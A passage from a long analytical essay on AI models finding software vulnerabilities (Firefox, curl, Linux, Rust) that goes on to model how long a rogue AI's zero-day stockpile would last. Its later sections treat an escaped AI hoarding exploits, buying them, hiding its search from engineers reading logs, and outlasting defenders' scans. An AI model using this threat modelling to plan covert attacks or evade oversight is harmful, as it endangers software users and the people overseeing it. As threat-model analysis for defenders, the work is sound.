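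The model can remove most false alarms if it can test them. When it suspects a memory error, it can write an input that should trigger the error and run the program with extra checks that turn any bad memory access into a crash. Most of the early results are about memory errors because they can be tested this way.

### From planted flaws to Firefox

For DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs. Seven teams built systems that combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers, and the systems had to work without human help. According to DARPA, they found 54 of the planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found only 37%. Planting flaws makes it possible to count how many the systems missed, but planted flaws may be easier or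 harder to find than real ones. The systems also found 18 real flaws.

Six months later, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues showed that a model could find flaws without a specially built system. They gave Opus 4.6 a simulated computer with ordinary programming tools and no special instructions on how to look for flaws. It found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and the researchers validated all of them. Some had been there for decades, in code that fuzzers had tested for millions of hours.

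One flaw was in CGIF, a library for GIF images. Its programmer had assumed that compressed data is always shorter than the original, which is nearly always true. But GIF's compression method keeps a table of patterns, and when the table is full, the method adds an extra marker to the output. With some unusual images, the compressed data is longer than the original and overflows the memory reserved for it. A fuzzer could run every line of the library and still miss this flaw, because only a very specific sequence of operations triggers it. Claude found it by understanding how the compression method works.

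Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the model it held back in April 2026, had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. It gave selected companies access so they could fix their software first. By May, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder, one partner, Cloudflare, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, and a lower false-alarm rate than human testers.

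Firefox is the best-documented case. *The zero-days are numbered*, by the browser's maker, Mozilla, counts 22 security fixes from the search with Opus 4.6 and 271 from the first search with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. It rates another 80 as moderate, because the victim would have to do something unusual, and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, and 423 in April 2026.

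Several of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old. One, which fuzzers had missed for years, could be triggered with just a table of more than 65,535 rows, the largest number that fits in 16 bits. It was the same kind of mistake as the wrapped counter in the badge printer.

Mozilla credits the jump from 22 to 271 equally to the better model and to its own improvements in how it directed the models and filtered their output. Earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false alarms for the method to be practical. The new system writes and runs a test for each suspected bug and discards any it can't reproduce. This is strong evidence, because Mozilla has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many holes its own browser had, and it fixed them.

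### How many alarms are false?

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier's website, compares Anthropic's announcement to a highlight reel. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 reviewed cases, but it didn't report how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. If a model produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them.

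Anthropic (2026) has since published a ledger that, by 2 November, listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The rate is high, but it covers only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first, so the rate may be lower for the rest. "Confirmed" also includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix, for instance because no attacker could reach the code. Anthropic regards the number of patches, 629, as a more reliable measure, though it lags because repairs take time.

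Severity ratings need checking too. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) describes a test in which Echo, a security company, ran three models on three popular libraries. The models rated 55 of their findings as high or critical, but when Echo tried to exploit them, only 31 turned out to be that serious. Another 11 worked but did much less damage than the model had predicted, and 13 didn't work at all. One of the three models wrote the exploits for these checks, so the test was not fully independent. Still, 31 serious flaws in three well-maintained libraries is a lot for a search that cost about $355.

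### From a flaw to a working exploit

A high-severity flaw in Firefox is usually not enough to take over a computer. The browser runs each website's code in a *sandbox*, a process with very few permissions. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that process controls only the sandbox and needs another flaw to get out. The operating system may then add more obstacles. Mozilla looks at each flaw's symptoms, such as a write outside the reserved memory, and assumes that a sufficiently determined attacker could use it, rather than building an exploit to check. Its count of 180 high-severity flaws therefore overstates how many ways an attacker has to take over a computer.

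Some of these obstacles worked. Mozilla had previously received several reports of sandbox escapes that all depended on changing certain shared objects in the browser. It locked those objects instead of fixing each flaw separately. When its engineers read the AI's logs, they saw that the model had tried this kind of escape many times and failed. This is useful evidence for defenders, because a design change stopped an entire class of attacks, including ones that nobody had reported.

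Models differ more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview got full control with 16 to 18 of them. GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on many other security tests, got full control with one or two.

By October 2026 the layers of a modern browser were no longer enough. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five results from an unreleased model:

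- In Chrome, one click by the user let the attacker run programs of the attacker's choice.
- In Safari, a chain of flaws also needed only one click.
- On Android, the model got past the lock screen.
- On Windows, it could put a machine out of action over a network.
- On Linux, it could run programs on a remote machine without the user doing anything.

These are complete attacks on some of the best-defended software in the world, and at least two required the model to combine several steps. They show that AI can exploit flaws as well as find them, so arguments that assume it can't no longer hold. However, five successes alone don't give a success rate, and in the first two cases the attacker still has to get somebody to click.

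### One flaw in curl

Curl is a program for downloading data, and billions of devices contain it or its library. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, arranged for Mythos Preview to scan it and expected a long list of flaws. He reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the scan found only one vulnerability, of low severity. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more vulnerabilities in curl, and he concluded that the alarm over Mythos was mostly marketing.

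Curl is small compared with a browser, it has a narrow job, and people had already scanned it with every major AI tool. Those earlier scans may have led to the removal of most of the flaws that a model could find, leaving few for Mythos however good it was. If so, the curl result is good news about what repeated searching can do for a small program.

But curl had more than one flaw left. After the scan, volunteers went looking for more, and the next big release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most ever in a single curl update. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* lists four as medium severity and 14 as low. So an excellent model had missed at least some flaws that people then found within weeks.

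None of the 18 was serious, though, and a later scan had similar results. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that its findings were trivial in severity. Many were things that no user had ever run into. He was considering leaving the programme if the findings didn't become more important. They would probably have been of little use to an attacker trying to get into computers through curl.

### Small models and the right function

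Another doubt about Mythos came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how its researchers isolated the code relevant to flaws in Anthropic's announcement and showed it to small, cheap models. All eight models, the smallest of which cost $0.11 per million tokens, found the flaw that Anthropic had highlighted in FreeBSD, an operating system. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model explained it fully and another partly, while a third called the code robust.

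Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model, and that running many adequate models on all the code will find more flaws than running one brilliant model on parts chosen by guesswork. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells such a system, but its track record is good, with more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects.

These tests left out what is arguably the hard part, finding the right function. The researchers had already done that for the models, and for the OpenBSD flaw their question included a hint about what might go wrong. Fort acknowledges that the tests did not involve searching a whole program. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, later asked several models to find vulnerabilities in the whole file. These included Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are much larger than the models AISLE used. None of them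 found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

A reader of Fort's article gave one of the small models the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then repeated this test with six models, three times each. Only one recognised the corrected code as safe every time. Three got it wrong every time, often with invented technical arguments. These three had also reported the flaw in the original function, so their reports did not distinguish vulnerable code from safe code.

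In the example with 100,000 functions, if each function takes 2,000 tokens to read, a model that costs $0.11 per million tokens can read the whole program for $22. If a person then needs an hour to check each of the 10,090 alarms, the checking takes about five years of full-time work. Cheap models can therefore do much of the searching, but only if something reliable checks their alarms. Checking can be automatic for memory errors, so a well-organised attacker may not need a model as good as Mythos. Automatic checking is much harder for other kinds of bugs.

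### Bugs that don't crash anything

In *No Room for Bugs* (2026), the computer scientist Hellerstein distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A bug that breaks one of a program's own rules is a *logic bug*, like the one in Saxe's medical database, which caused no crash. Drescher observes in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (2026) that researchers are paying more attention to these bugs as more programmers switch to memory-safe languages.

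*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the study, published in December 2026, in which Anthropic compared its four methods of finding bugs. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed: nine in the database SQLite, eight in an image library and four in compression programs. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the unfixed code, and it had to produce an input that gave different results in the unfixed and fixed versions. Each method had three attempts at each bug. In one set of trials the researchers also told the model which rule the program was breaking, and in the other it had to work that out from the code.

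| Method | What it involves | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | The model reads the code, forms suspicions and tests them | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | The model tries to argue that the code is correct and looks for where the argument fails | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | A tool treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and looks for values that break the rule | 0 | 13 |
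| Fuzzing | The model writes checks for a fuzzer, which tries many inputs | 0 | 1 |

The model spotted even the 13 while reading the code, and the symbolic tool confirmed only two of them. Nearly all the findings in this study came from reading and reasoning, while automated methods used for decades contributed almost nothing.

With informal proofs, knowing the rule raised the score from 8 to 21. This should favour defenders, who can write down what their program is supposed to do, whereas an attacker has to guess. But the trials with the rule were easier than real life, because the researchers supplied the one rule they knew the program broke. A real owner would have to write down hundreds of rules and wouldn't know which mattered.

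The models are also improving quickly. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, found one of the 21 bugs by code review, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports a general improvement in finding vulnerabilities. The scores probably exaggerate the trend in logic bugs, because 21 is a small sample and, as *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) points out, the newer models have memorized some of the old bugs.

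The new flaws they found don't have that problem. One was in a helper program in macOS, Apple's desktop operating system. Antipov explains that any user of the machine could change who owned system files and so take complete control. The memory protections in Apple's newer chips didn't prevent this, because the program never misused memory. Apple has fixed the flaw. Another flaw, in the security module Caliptra, let someone replace the module's software after the check that it was genuine but before it ran.

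Two of the other targets were programs meant to keep other programs safe. One was the Linux kernel's checker for small pieces of code that programs load into the kernel. The researchers found more than a hundred ways it could approve code it should have rejected. Because of one flaw, dating from 2020, the checker could treat the lower half of a 64-bit number as nonzero just because the whole number was nonzero. (The number 4,294,967,296 isn't zero, but its lowest 32 bits all are.) The checker could therefore approve code that read memory it shouldn't, which a user could exploit to gain extra permissions.

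They also found several dozen cases in which the Rust compiler accepts programs that break the language's safety rules. One such program uses memory it has already freed, which Rust is supposed to prevent. An ordinary programmer is unlikely to write such a program by accident. But a logic bug in a tool that enforces memory safety can allow memory errors, so rewriting old software in Rust doesn't completely eliminate them.

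### Estimating what remains

A long list of repaired flaws doesn't show whether a program has few flaws left or many. We can estimate the number left with the method biologists use to count the fish in a lake.

Suppose two teams search the same program independently. One finds 40 flaws and the other finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 50 flaws, or 20%. If it is equally good at finding flaws in general, its 40 flaws must be about 20% of all the flaws, so there are about 200. In symbols, if the teams find a and b flaws with m in common, the estimated total is

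N = a × b / m = 40 × 50 / 10 = 200.

The teams found 80 different flaws between them (40 + 50 − 10), so about 120 remain. This estimate is rough because it depends on the small number of flaws that both teams found. If that number had been 7 or 13 by chance, the estimated total would have been 286 or 154.

The method assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the other team. Similar models violate this assumption. They were trained on much the same data, so they probably find the same obvious mistakes and miss the same subtle ones. Their lists overlap more than independent lists would, which makes m too large and the estimate of N too low.

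For example, suppose Mozilla had run Opus 4.6 on Firefox twice and found 22 flaws each time, with 16 in common. The estimate would have been 22 × 22 / 16, or about 30. A few weeks later, Mythos Preview found 271 using a better search method. The estimate would have been a fair count of the flaws Opus 4.6 could find in that kind of search, but nearly useless for judging how many flaws Firefox had.

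Searches that work in different ways give a better estimate. Google runs both Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, and BigSleep, an AI system, on new code in V8. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares what they reported between April and September 2026. Excluding duplicates and reports that led to no fix, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37. The overlap was 25%, but Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate it. One likely reason is that once developers fix a flaw found by one tool, the other can no longer find it. In separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%.

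The estimated number of remaining flaws depends heavily on which of those two overlap figures is used. If the overlap is a share of all the different flaws found, 25% means the tools found about 16 flaws in common and 66 different flaws altogether. The estimated total is then 45 × 37 / 16, or 104, which leaves 38 still to be found. An overlap of 60% means about 31 in common and an estimated total of 54, of which only 3 remain. Both estimates cover only flaws that such tools can find. Groß recommends that companies run both tools, because each finds many flaws that the other misses.

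False alarms push the estimate in the opposite direction, because different models tend to produce different ones. If 10 of the first team's 40 flaws and 10 of the second team's 50 were false, and none of these false alarms were on both lists, the correct total would be 30 × 40 / 10, or 120 instead of 200. Echo's three models produced 121 findings, and 100 of these were each reported by only one model. Smith quotes an Echo researcher who expects another model to find more. That is probably right, but at least 13 of the findings didn't work, so the small overlap makes the number of remaining flaws look larger than it is.

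### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Security researchers were arguing about how many flaws remain in software long before AI could look for them. If flaws are *sparse*, each repair removes a noticeable share of what an attacker can use, and a persistent defender can remove nearly all of them. If flaws are *dense*, there are so many that one repair hardly changes the attacker's chances. Density also affects how often two searchers find the same flaw, and therefore how long a stockpile of flaws lasts.

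Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that the evidence that finding flaws reduces the number left in software was weak. If it doesn't, publishing flaws might do more harm than good, because every published flaw helps attackers against people who haven't installed the patch.

A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this on OpenBSD in *Milk or Wine*. They traced the vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years back to the version in which each first appeared, and 62% had been there since before the study period began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time, and the statistical evidence for the decline was strong. So OpenBSD improved with age, but slowly. Even in a project famous for its care, the median old flaw lasted at least 2.6 years after the study period began.

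Their result supports the view that flaws are sparse enough to be worth removing. But they could count only reported flaws, so they measured a decline in the flaws that human experts could find at the time. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found was in OpenBSD for most of the period they studied, and for another two decades afterwards. Software that seems to have few flaws left can therefore still have many that better searchers would find.

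Mozilla's optimistic announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, declares that "the defects are finite" and that it is becoming possible to find them all. Any program that stops changing must have a finite number of defects, but the claim about finding them all is a forecast, and two weeks later Mozilla acknowledged that it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's existing bugs. The result from curl fits the forecast quite well, since the flaws remaining in that small program after many searches were mostly minor. But Chrome, Windows and Linux had also been searched many times, and in October they still contained flaws that could be used for complete attacks.

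Large programs also keep changing, which introduces new flaws. Google's two tools check code that programmers have just added to V8, and in six months they found at least 50 different vulnerabilities there, or about two a week. Even if Google removed every old flaw, new ones would keep appearing at a similar rate. Software that rarely changes, such as a pump controller's, has a much better chance of becoming free of flaws, provided that somebody searches for them.

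## Calculating how long a stockpile of zero-days lasts

An AI that finds a zero-day can use it immediately or save it for later. If it waits, someone may fix the flaw at any time, and the AI may not know until its exploit fails. Whether an AI could stockpile enough zero-days for a large attack depends on how quickly it finds them and how quickly others fix them.

### Four ways to lose a zero-day

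The most obvious way a stockpile shrinks is rediscovery, when someone else finds the same vulnerability. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes how a Google researcher and a Finnish security company independently found Heartbleed within days of each other, after it had been in OpenSSL for years.

A programmer may also remove a flaw unknowingly while rewriting the code around it. Exploit developers interviewed for Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) said that most of their exploits stopped working this way. Code changes can help an attacker too. One vulnerability in the study was useless in the 32-bit version of a system but became exploitable when the 64-bit version came out, and nobody patched it for more than five years.

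Using a flaw can also reveal it, because attacks leave traces. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites Google's count of 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, which includes only those that somebody noticed. If each use had a 1% chance of exposing the flaw, the chance of exposure would be 63% after 100 uses and nearly 100% after 1,000. An attacker who strikes all 1,000 targets at once avoids this problem, because defenders who discover the flaw at one target are too late to protect the others.

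Finally, someone can steal the stockpile. The best-known case is EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA built for a flaw in Windows file-sharing software and reportedly used for more than five years. It could take over a computer across a network without the user doing anything. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 unpatched computers in about 150 countries, disrupting British hospitals.

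Herr and colleagues note that someone else's attacks had already revealed only one of five serious flaws in the leak. This suggests that most of the NSA's flaws were hard for others to find, though five is a tiny sample and may not be typical. But the thieves got all the flaws at once, regardless of how hard they were to find.

### RAND's look inside a real stockpile

Ablon and Bogart work at RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government. They obtained records of 207 exploits from a group of exploit developers they code-named BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's developers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its stock is probably similar to an intelligence agency's. The records cover 2002 to 2016 but omit 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

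Three analysts searched public sources for signs that anyone else had found each flaw, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. By March 2016 the flaws had fared as follows:

| What had happened to the flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software that someone maintained | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that nobody maintained | 13 |
| Someone else had made it public | 75 |
| BUSBY had made it public | 8 |
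| Code changes had removed it | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

Ablon and Bogart estimated how long a flaw stays secret using the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still secret or made public by someone else. A simple average of the lifetimes would have been too low because many of the flaws were still secret, so they fitted a curve that assumes the same risk of discovery every year. The mean life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

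The 6.9 years is the time until somebody else makes the flaw public, which isn't the same as the time the exploit remains useful. The calculation leaves out the 21 flaws that code changes removed, so an exploit's useful life against up-to-date software must be shorter. (It's odd that the developers blamed code changes for most of their losses, since the table has more than three times as many public disclosures.)

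Another often-quoted figure from the study is that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. At a constant 5.7% a year, flaws would last about 17 years on average, but the study's mean life of 6.9 years implies a yearly loss of 13.5%. The figures differ partly because 5.7% is the median of the yearly losses, which gives little weight to bad years, and partly because Ablon and Bogart calculated it for a stock that included flaws they had left out of the lifetime estimate. For someone planning a stockpile, 13.5% is the safer figure.

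### Flaws that two people report

Herr and colleagues approached the question from the other side. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities that people had reported to the makers of four programs, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many had at least two independent reports. The overall share was 12.7%, but the programs differed widely:

| Program | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once |
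|---|---|---|
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |

OpenSSL's figure is the least reliable because the project kept poor records of second reports of the same bug. For instance, it credited only one of Heartbleed's two discoverers.

These percentages probably underestimate how often people find the same flaw. Once a patch is public, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again, so the count stops after a few weeks or months. In Chrome, 6.9% of vulnerabilities had a second report within a month of the first. If second reports had continued at that pace, 58% would have had one within a year. The pace slowed partly because people find the easiest flaws first and partly because patches ended the count, but we can't tell from these data how much each contributed.

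On the other hand, a reported flaw is probably easier to find than one an intelligence agency would choose to keep. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most serious flaws had more than one discoverer, compared with 28.1% of those in the next category down.

Herr and colleagues gave higher rediscovery rates in the first version of their paper. They lowered the figures for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points after finding that some of the "duplicates" came from Google's own automatic fuzzer or from one person reporting twice. They had also suggested in the first version that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping secret. They removed this calculation from the revision because nobody outside the government knows what the flaws it keeps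 secret are like.

The revised paper still disputes RAND's 5.7%, and especially its finding that others discover less than 1% of a stockpile within 90 days. But RAND measured how often the public finds flaws that one skilled private group has found, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two people find the same flaw. The yearly figures are also much closer if we use the 13.5% implied by RAND's mean life instead of 5.7%.

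Both studies cover people searching with the tools of their time, so a flaw that would have stayed secret for seven years in 2010 may not last nearly as long now. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses rediscovery of flaws in Firefox and Chromium to measure how hard flaws are to find, and concludes that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find others. If so, AI searches by defenders should both remove flaws from existing stockpiles and make replacements harder to find.

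### How large the stock gets

Suppose an attacker finds d zero-days a year and loses its stock at a yearly rate λ (the Greek letter lambda). If it holds S flaws, it loses λS a year. The stock grows as long as d is greater than λS, and settles when they are equal:

S = d / λ.

If the rate λ is constant, the mean life of a flaw is 1/λ, so the stock also equals the number of flaws found each year times their mean life in years.

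If an attacker finds 10 new flaws a year and each lasts 6.9 years on average, the stock settles at 69. If the mean life falls to six months (λ = 2 per year), the same 10 discoveries a year maintain a stock of only 5. To keep 69, the attacker would have to find 138 a year.

When flaws last for years, the stock takes a long time to level off. An attacker who starts with nothing and finds 10 flaws a year, each lasting 6.9 years on average, will have about 9 after one year. The stock will eventually level off at 69, but it will take about 16 years to reach 90% of that. If flaws last six months on average, the attacker will have about 4 after the first year. Over one year, then, making flaws last 14 times as long only about doubles the stock, while finding them ten times as fast multiplies it by ten. For an AI that needs a stockpile quickly, the speed of discovery matters more than how long each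 flaw lasts.

An AI might also find many flaws quickly and then have to stop, perhaps because it lost access to its computing power. If it found 500 in a week, it would still have about 430 a year later if the flaws had a mean life of 6.9 years, but only about 68 if they had a mean life of six months.

### The chance that something survives

If λ is constant, the chance that one exploit still works after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The chance that it has stopped working is therefore 1 − e^(−λt). If the attacker has n exploits and loses them independently, we multiply that chance by itself n times to get the chance that all have stopped working. The chance that at least one still works is

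1 − (1 − e^(−λt))^n.

For ten exploits after half a year at λ = 2, each has a 37% chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one survives is about 99%. But this falls quickly if the attacker waits longer:

| Time held | One exploit, mean life 6.9 years | One exploit, mean life six months | At least one of ten, mean life six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 93% | 37% | 99% |
| One year | 87% | 14% | 77% |
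| Two years | 75% | 2% | 17% |

If zero-day exploits last six months on average, an attacker needs a stockpile of 32 to have a 99% chance that at least one still works after a year, and about 250 for the same chance after two years.

All this assumes that one working flaw is enough, but breaking into a computer through its browser usually takes several. Suppose an attacker has 30 flaws arranged in ten fixed chains of three, and a chain fails if any of its flaws does. At λ = 2, each chain has a 5% chance of lasting half a year, and the chance that at least one of the ten lasts is 40%. If the attacker instead has ten interchangeable flaws for each of the three steps, the chance of having a working chain after half a year rises to 97%. Real exploits are somewhere between these extremes, because parts written for one chain often need work before they fit another.

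### When one search finds them all

The least realistic assumption in these calculations is that the attacker loses each exploit independently of the others. The Shadow Brokers' leak violated this assumption, because one theft exposed many tools. Researchers' searches can also expose several flaws together. Ablon and Bogart warned that even deeply buried flaws could be rediscovered at a high rate if several researchers used the same techniques. Herr and colleagues observed that when well-known researchers publish a flaw in a component, others start looking there.

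AI makes this problem much worse for an attacker with a stockpile if the defenders can run the same model on the same code. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do so within half a year and find all ten of the attacker's flaws, and that if they don't, each exploit independently has a 74% chance of surviving. Each exploit then has an overall chance of 37%, as before, but the chance that at least one survives is 50% instead of 99%. Even if the attacker had a hundred flaws that the same search would find, that chance would still be 50%.

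A real search would probably miss some of the flaws. If it had an independent 60% chance of finding each of the ten, it would have less than a 1% chance of finding them all. With a 95% chance for each, it would have a 60% chance of finding them all. The result therefore depends heavily on how consistently a model finds the same flaws across repeated runs, and on how similar the defender's model is to the attacker's. Echo's three models mostly reported different findings, which suggests that an attacker with an unusual model would lose less of its stock.

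The closest thing to a real example of such a search is the one run on Firefox. Pesoli and colleagues report 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview for a single release, Firefox 150. Anyone hoarding Firefox flaws found with a similar model could have lost many of them in that update, at least on computers that installed it.

An attacker can protect its stockpile by collecting flaws in many programs, since a search of Firefox doesn't reveal flaws in Windows. It can also search with methods that defenders don't use. But if it has to get into one particular system, flaws in other software don't help, and its access depends on nobody searching that system thoroughly.

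### What substantial resources can buy

People who worry about stockpiles often imagine an AI with substantial resources. It could spend them on more searching, better models than other people have, or secrecy, but money doesn't buy all of these equally well.

The cost of searching is the easiest to calculate. Pesoli and colleagues divide the total cost of generating and checking suspected flaws by the number that turn out to be real. Suppose a model produces 1,000 suspected flaws for $5,000, a person checks each for $100, and 100 are real. Each real flaw costs $1,050. If the model were ten times cheaper, each would still cost $1,005, because nearly all the money goes on checking. But if an AI could check each suspected flaw for $1, the cost would fall to $60. Adding computing power therefore uncovers many more real flaws when the checking is automatic. If only a fifth of the real flaws are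 exploitable, a usable flaw costs at least five times as much.

A rich attacker could also buy exploits. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a Chrome zero-day and $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day. Maintaining a stock of 69 by buying 10 a year at $3 million each would cost $30 million a year. If the mean life were six months, the attacker would have to buy 138 a year, which would cost $414 million. Some governments could afford that, but few criminals could. These prices are for reliable exploits that nobody else has, so an AI would spend less finding its own.

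Bought flaws may not last, either. Nine of BUSBY's exploits used flaws from outside sellers, and by 2016 it had lost all nine. Seven had become public, on average after less than a year and a half, and code changes had removed the other two. Nine is a small sample, but a shorter life is plausible because buyers have difficulty enforcing their usual demand that a seller offer the flaw to nobody else.

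Secrecy is harder to achieve. The NSA had plenty of money and experts in keeping secrets, but it still lost EternalBlue. An AI wouldn't have employees who could leak its stockpile, but a large search takes a lot of computing power, which someone has to supply and bill for. If the AI is still running on its developer's computers, it also has to hide the search from anyone who reads the logs. Even if it finds flaws faster than anyone else, it could lose them all if one engineer notices what it is doing.

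### How long a lead lasts

The most useful asset would be a model that finds flaws no other model can. How long this advantage lasts depends on how quickly other models catch up. *Open-weight* models are a good measure of this because anyone can download them and run them privately, so their makers can't control who uses them or what for.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with older models available only through their developers. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short security tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months,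 down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6.

Neither comparison showed that open-weight models could match the big jump in ability in April from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still couldn't. In the joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment, it got full control with none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the leading models averaged 20.

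GLM-5.3 came much closer in August. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai explains in *GLM-5.3* that both versions have the same base model, so the whole improvement came from further training. The company also says the model's security skills developed faster than expected.

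*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. This was about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to do so. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and restricts its own strongest models, so it is useful to have other people's measurements of the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a slightly longer lag using a combined index of security tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm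 Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models.

Z.ai acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at the later stages of exploiting them. Finding flaws is still a threat to stockpiles, because someone who reports a flaw can ruin an exploit without knowing how to build one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai says its models have already found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.ai also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and each scan might remove an exploit from someone's stockpile.

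These measurements suggest that flaws only the best model can find might stay secret for roughly half a year before almost anyone can search with a similar model. This is an inference, and a stockpile could shrink much sooner if another leading company, or the developer of the hoarding AI, searched the same code with an equally good model. It could also last much longer, because a capable model can only find flaws in programs that somebody runs it on. People will search browsers and the Linux kernel within days of a new model's release, but they may never search a controller in a small water plant.

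If losses come mainly from new models, they will come in waves. A stockpile might be almost intact after five months, then lose most of its flaws in heavily searched software within weeks of a model's release. The formula with a constant λ would then underestimate how much of the stockpile still works shortly before the release and overestimate it shortly after. An AI that keeps improving can replace the lost flaws with ones the new models still miss, but if an AI has escaped and can't train itself further, its lead only shrinks.

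### Hoarding or searching again

Stockpiling works best against software that rarely changes and that few people search for flaws. The extreme case is software that nobody maintains, like the programs with BUSBY's 13 "immortal" flaws. Nobody will issue a patch, so an exploit stays useful for as long as the old machines running the software remain in use, and factories and power grids have many old machines. Even in maintained software, an exploit still works on computers whose owners delay installing patches, as WannaCry showed.

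An AI also needs a stockpile if it expects to lose the ability to search for new flaws. For instance, it might have a large data centre now but only a few stolen computers after escaping. It also needs one if it must attack many different systems at once, because it can't stop to look for a new flaw whenever an exploit fails.

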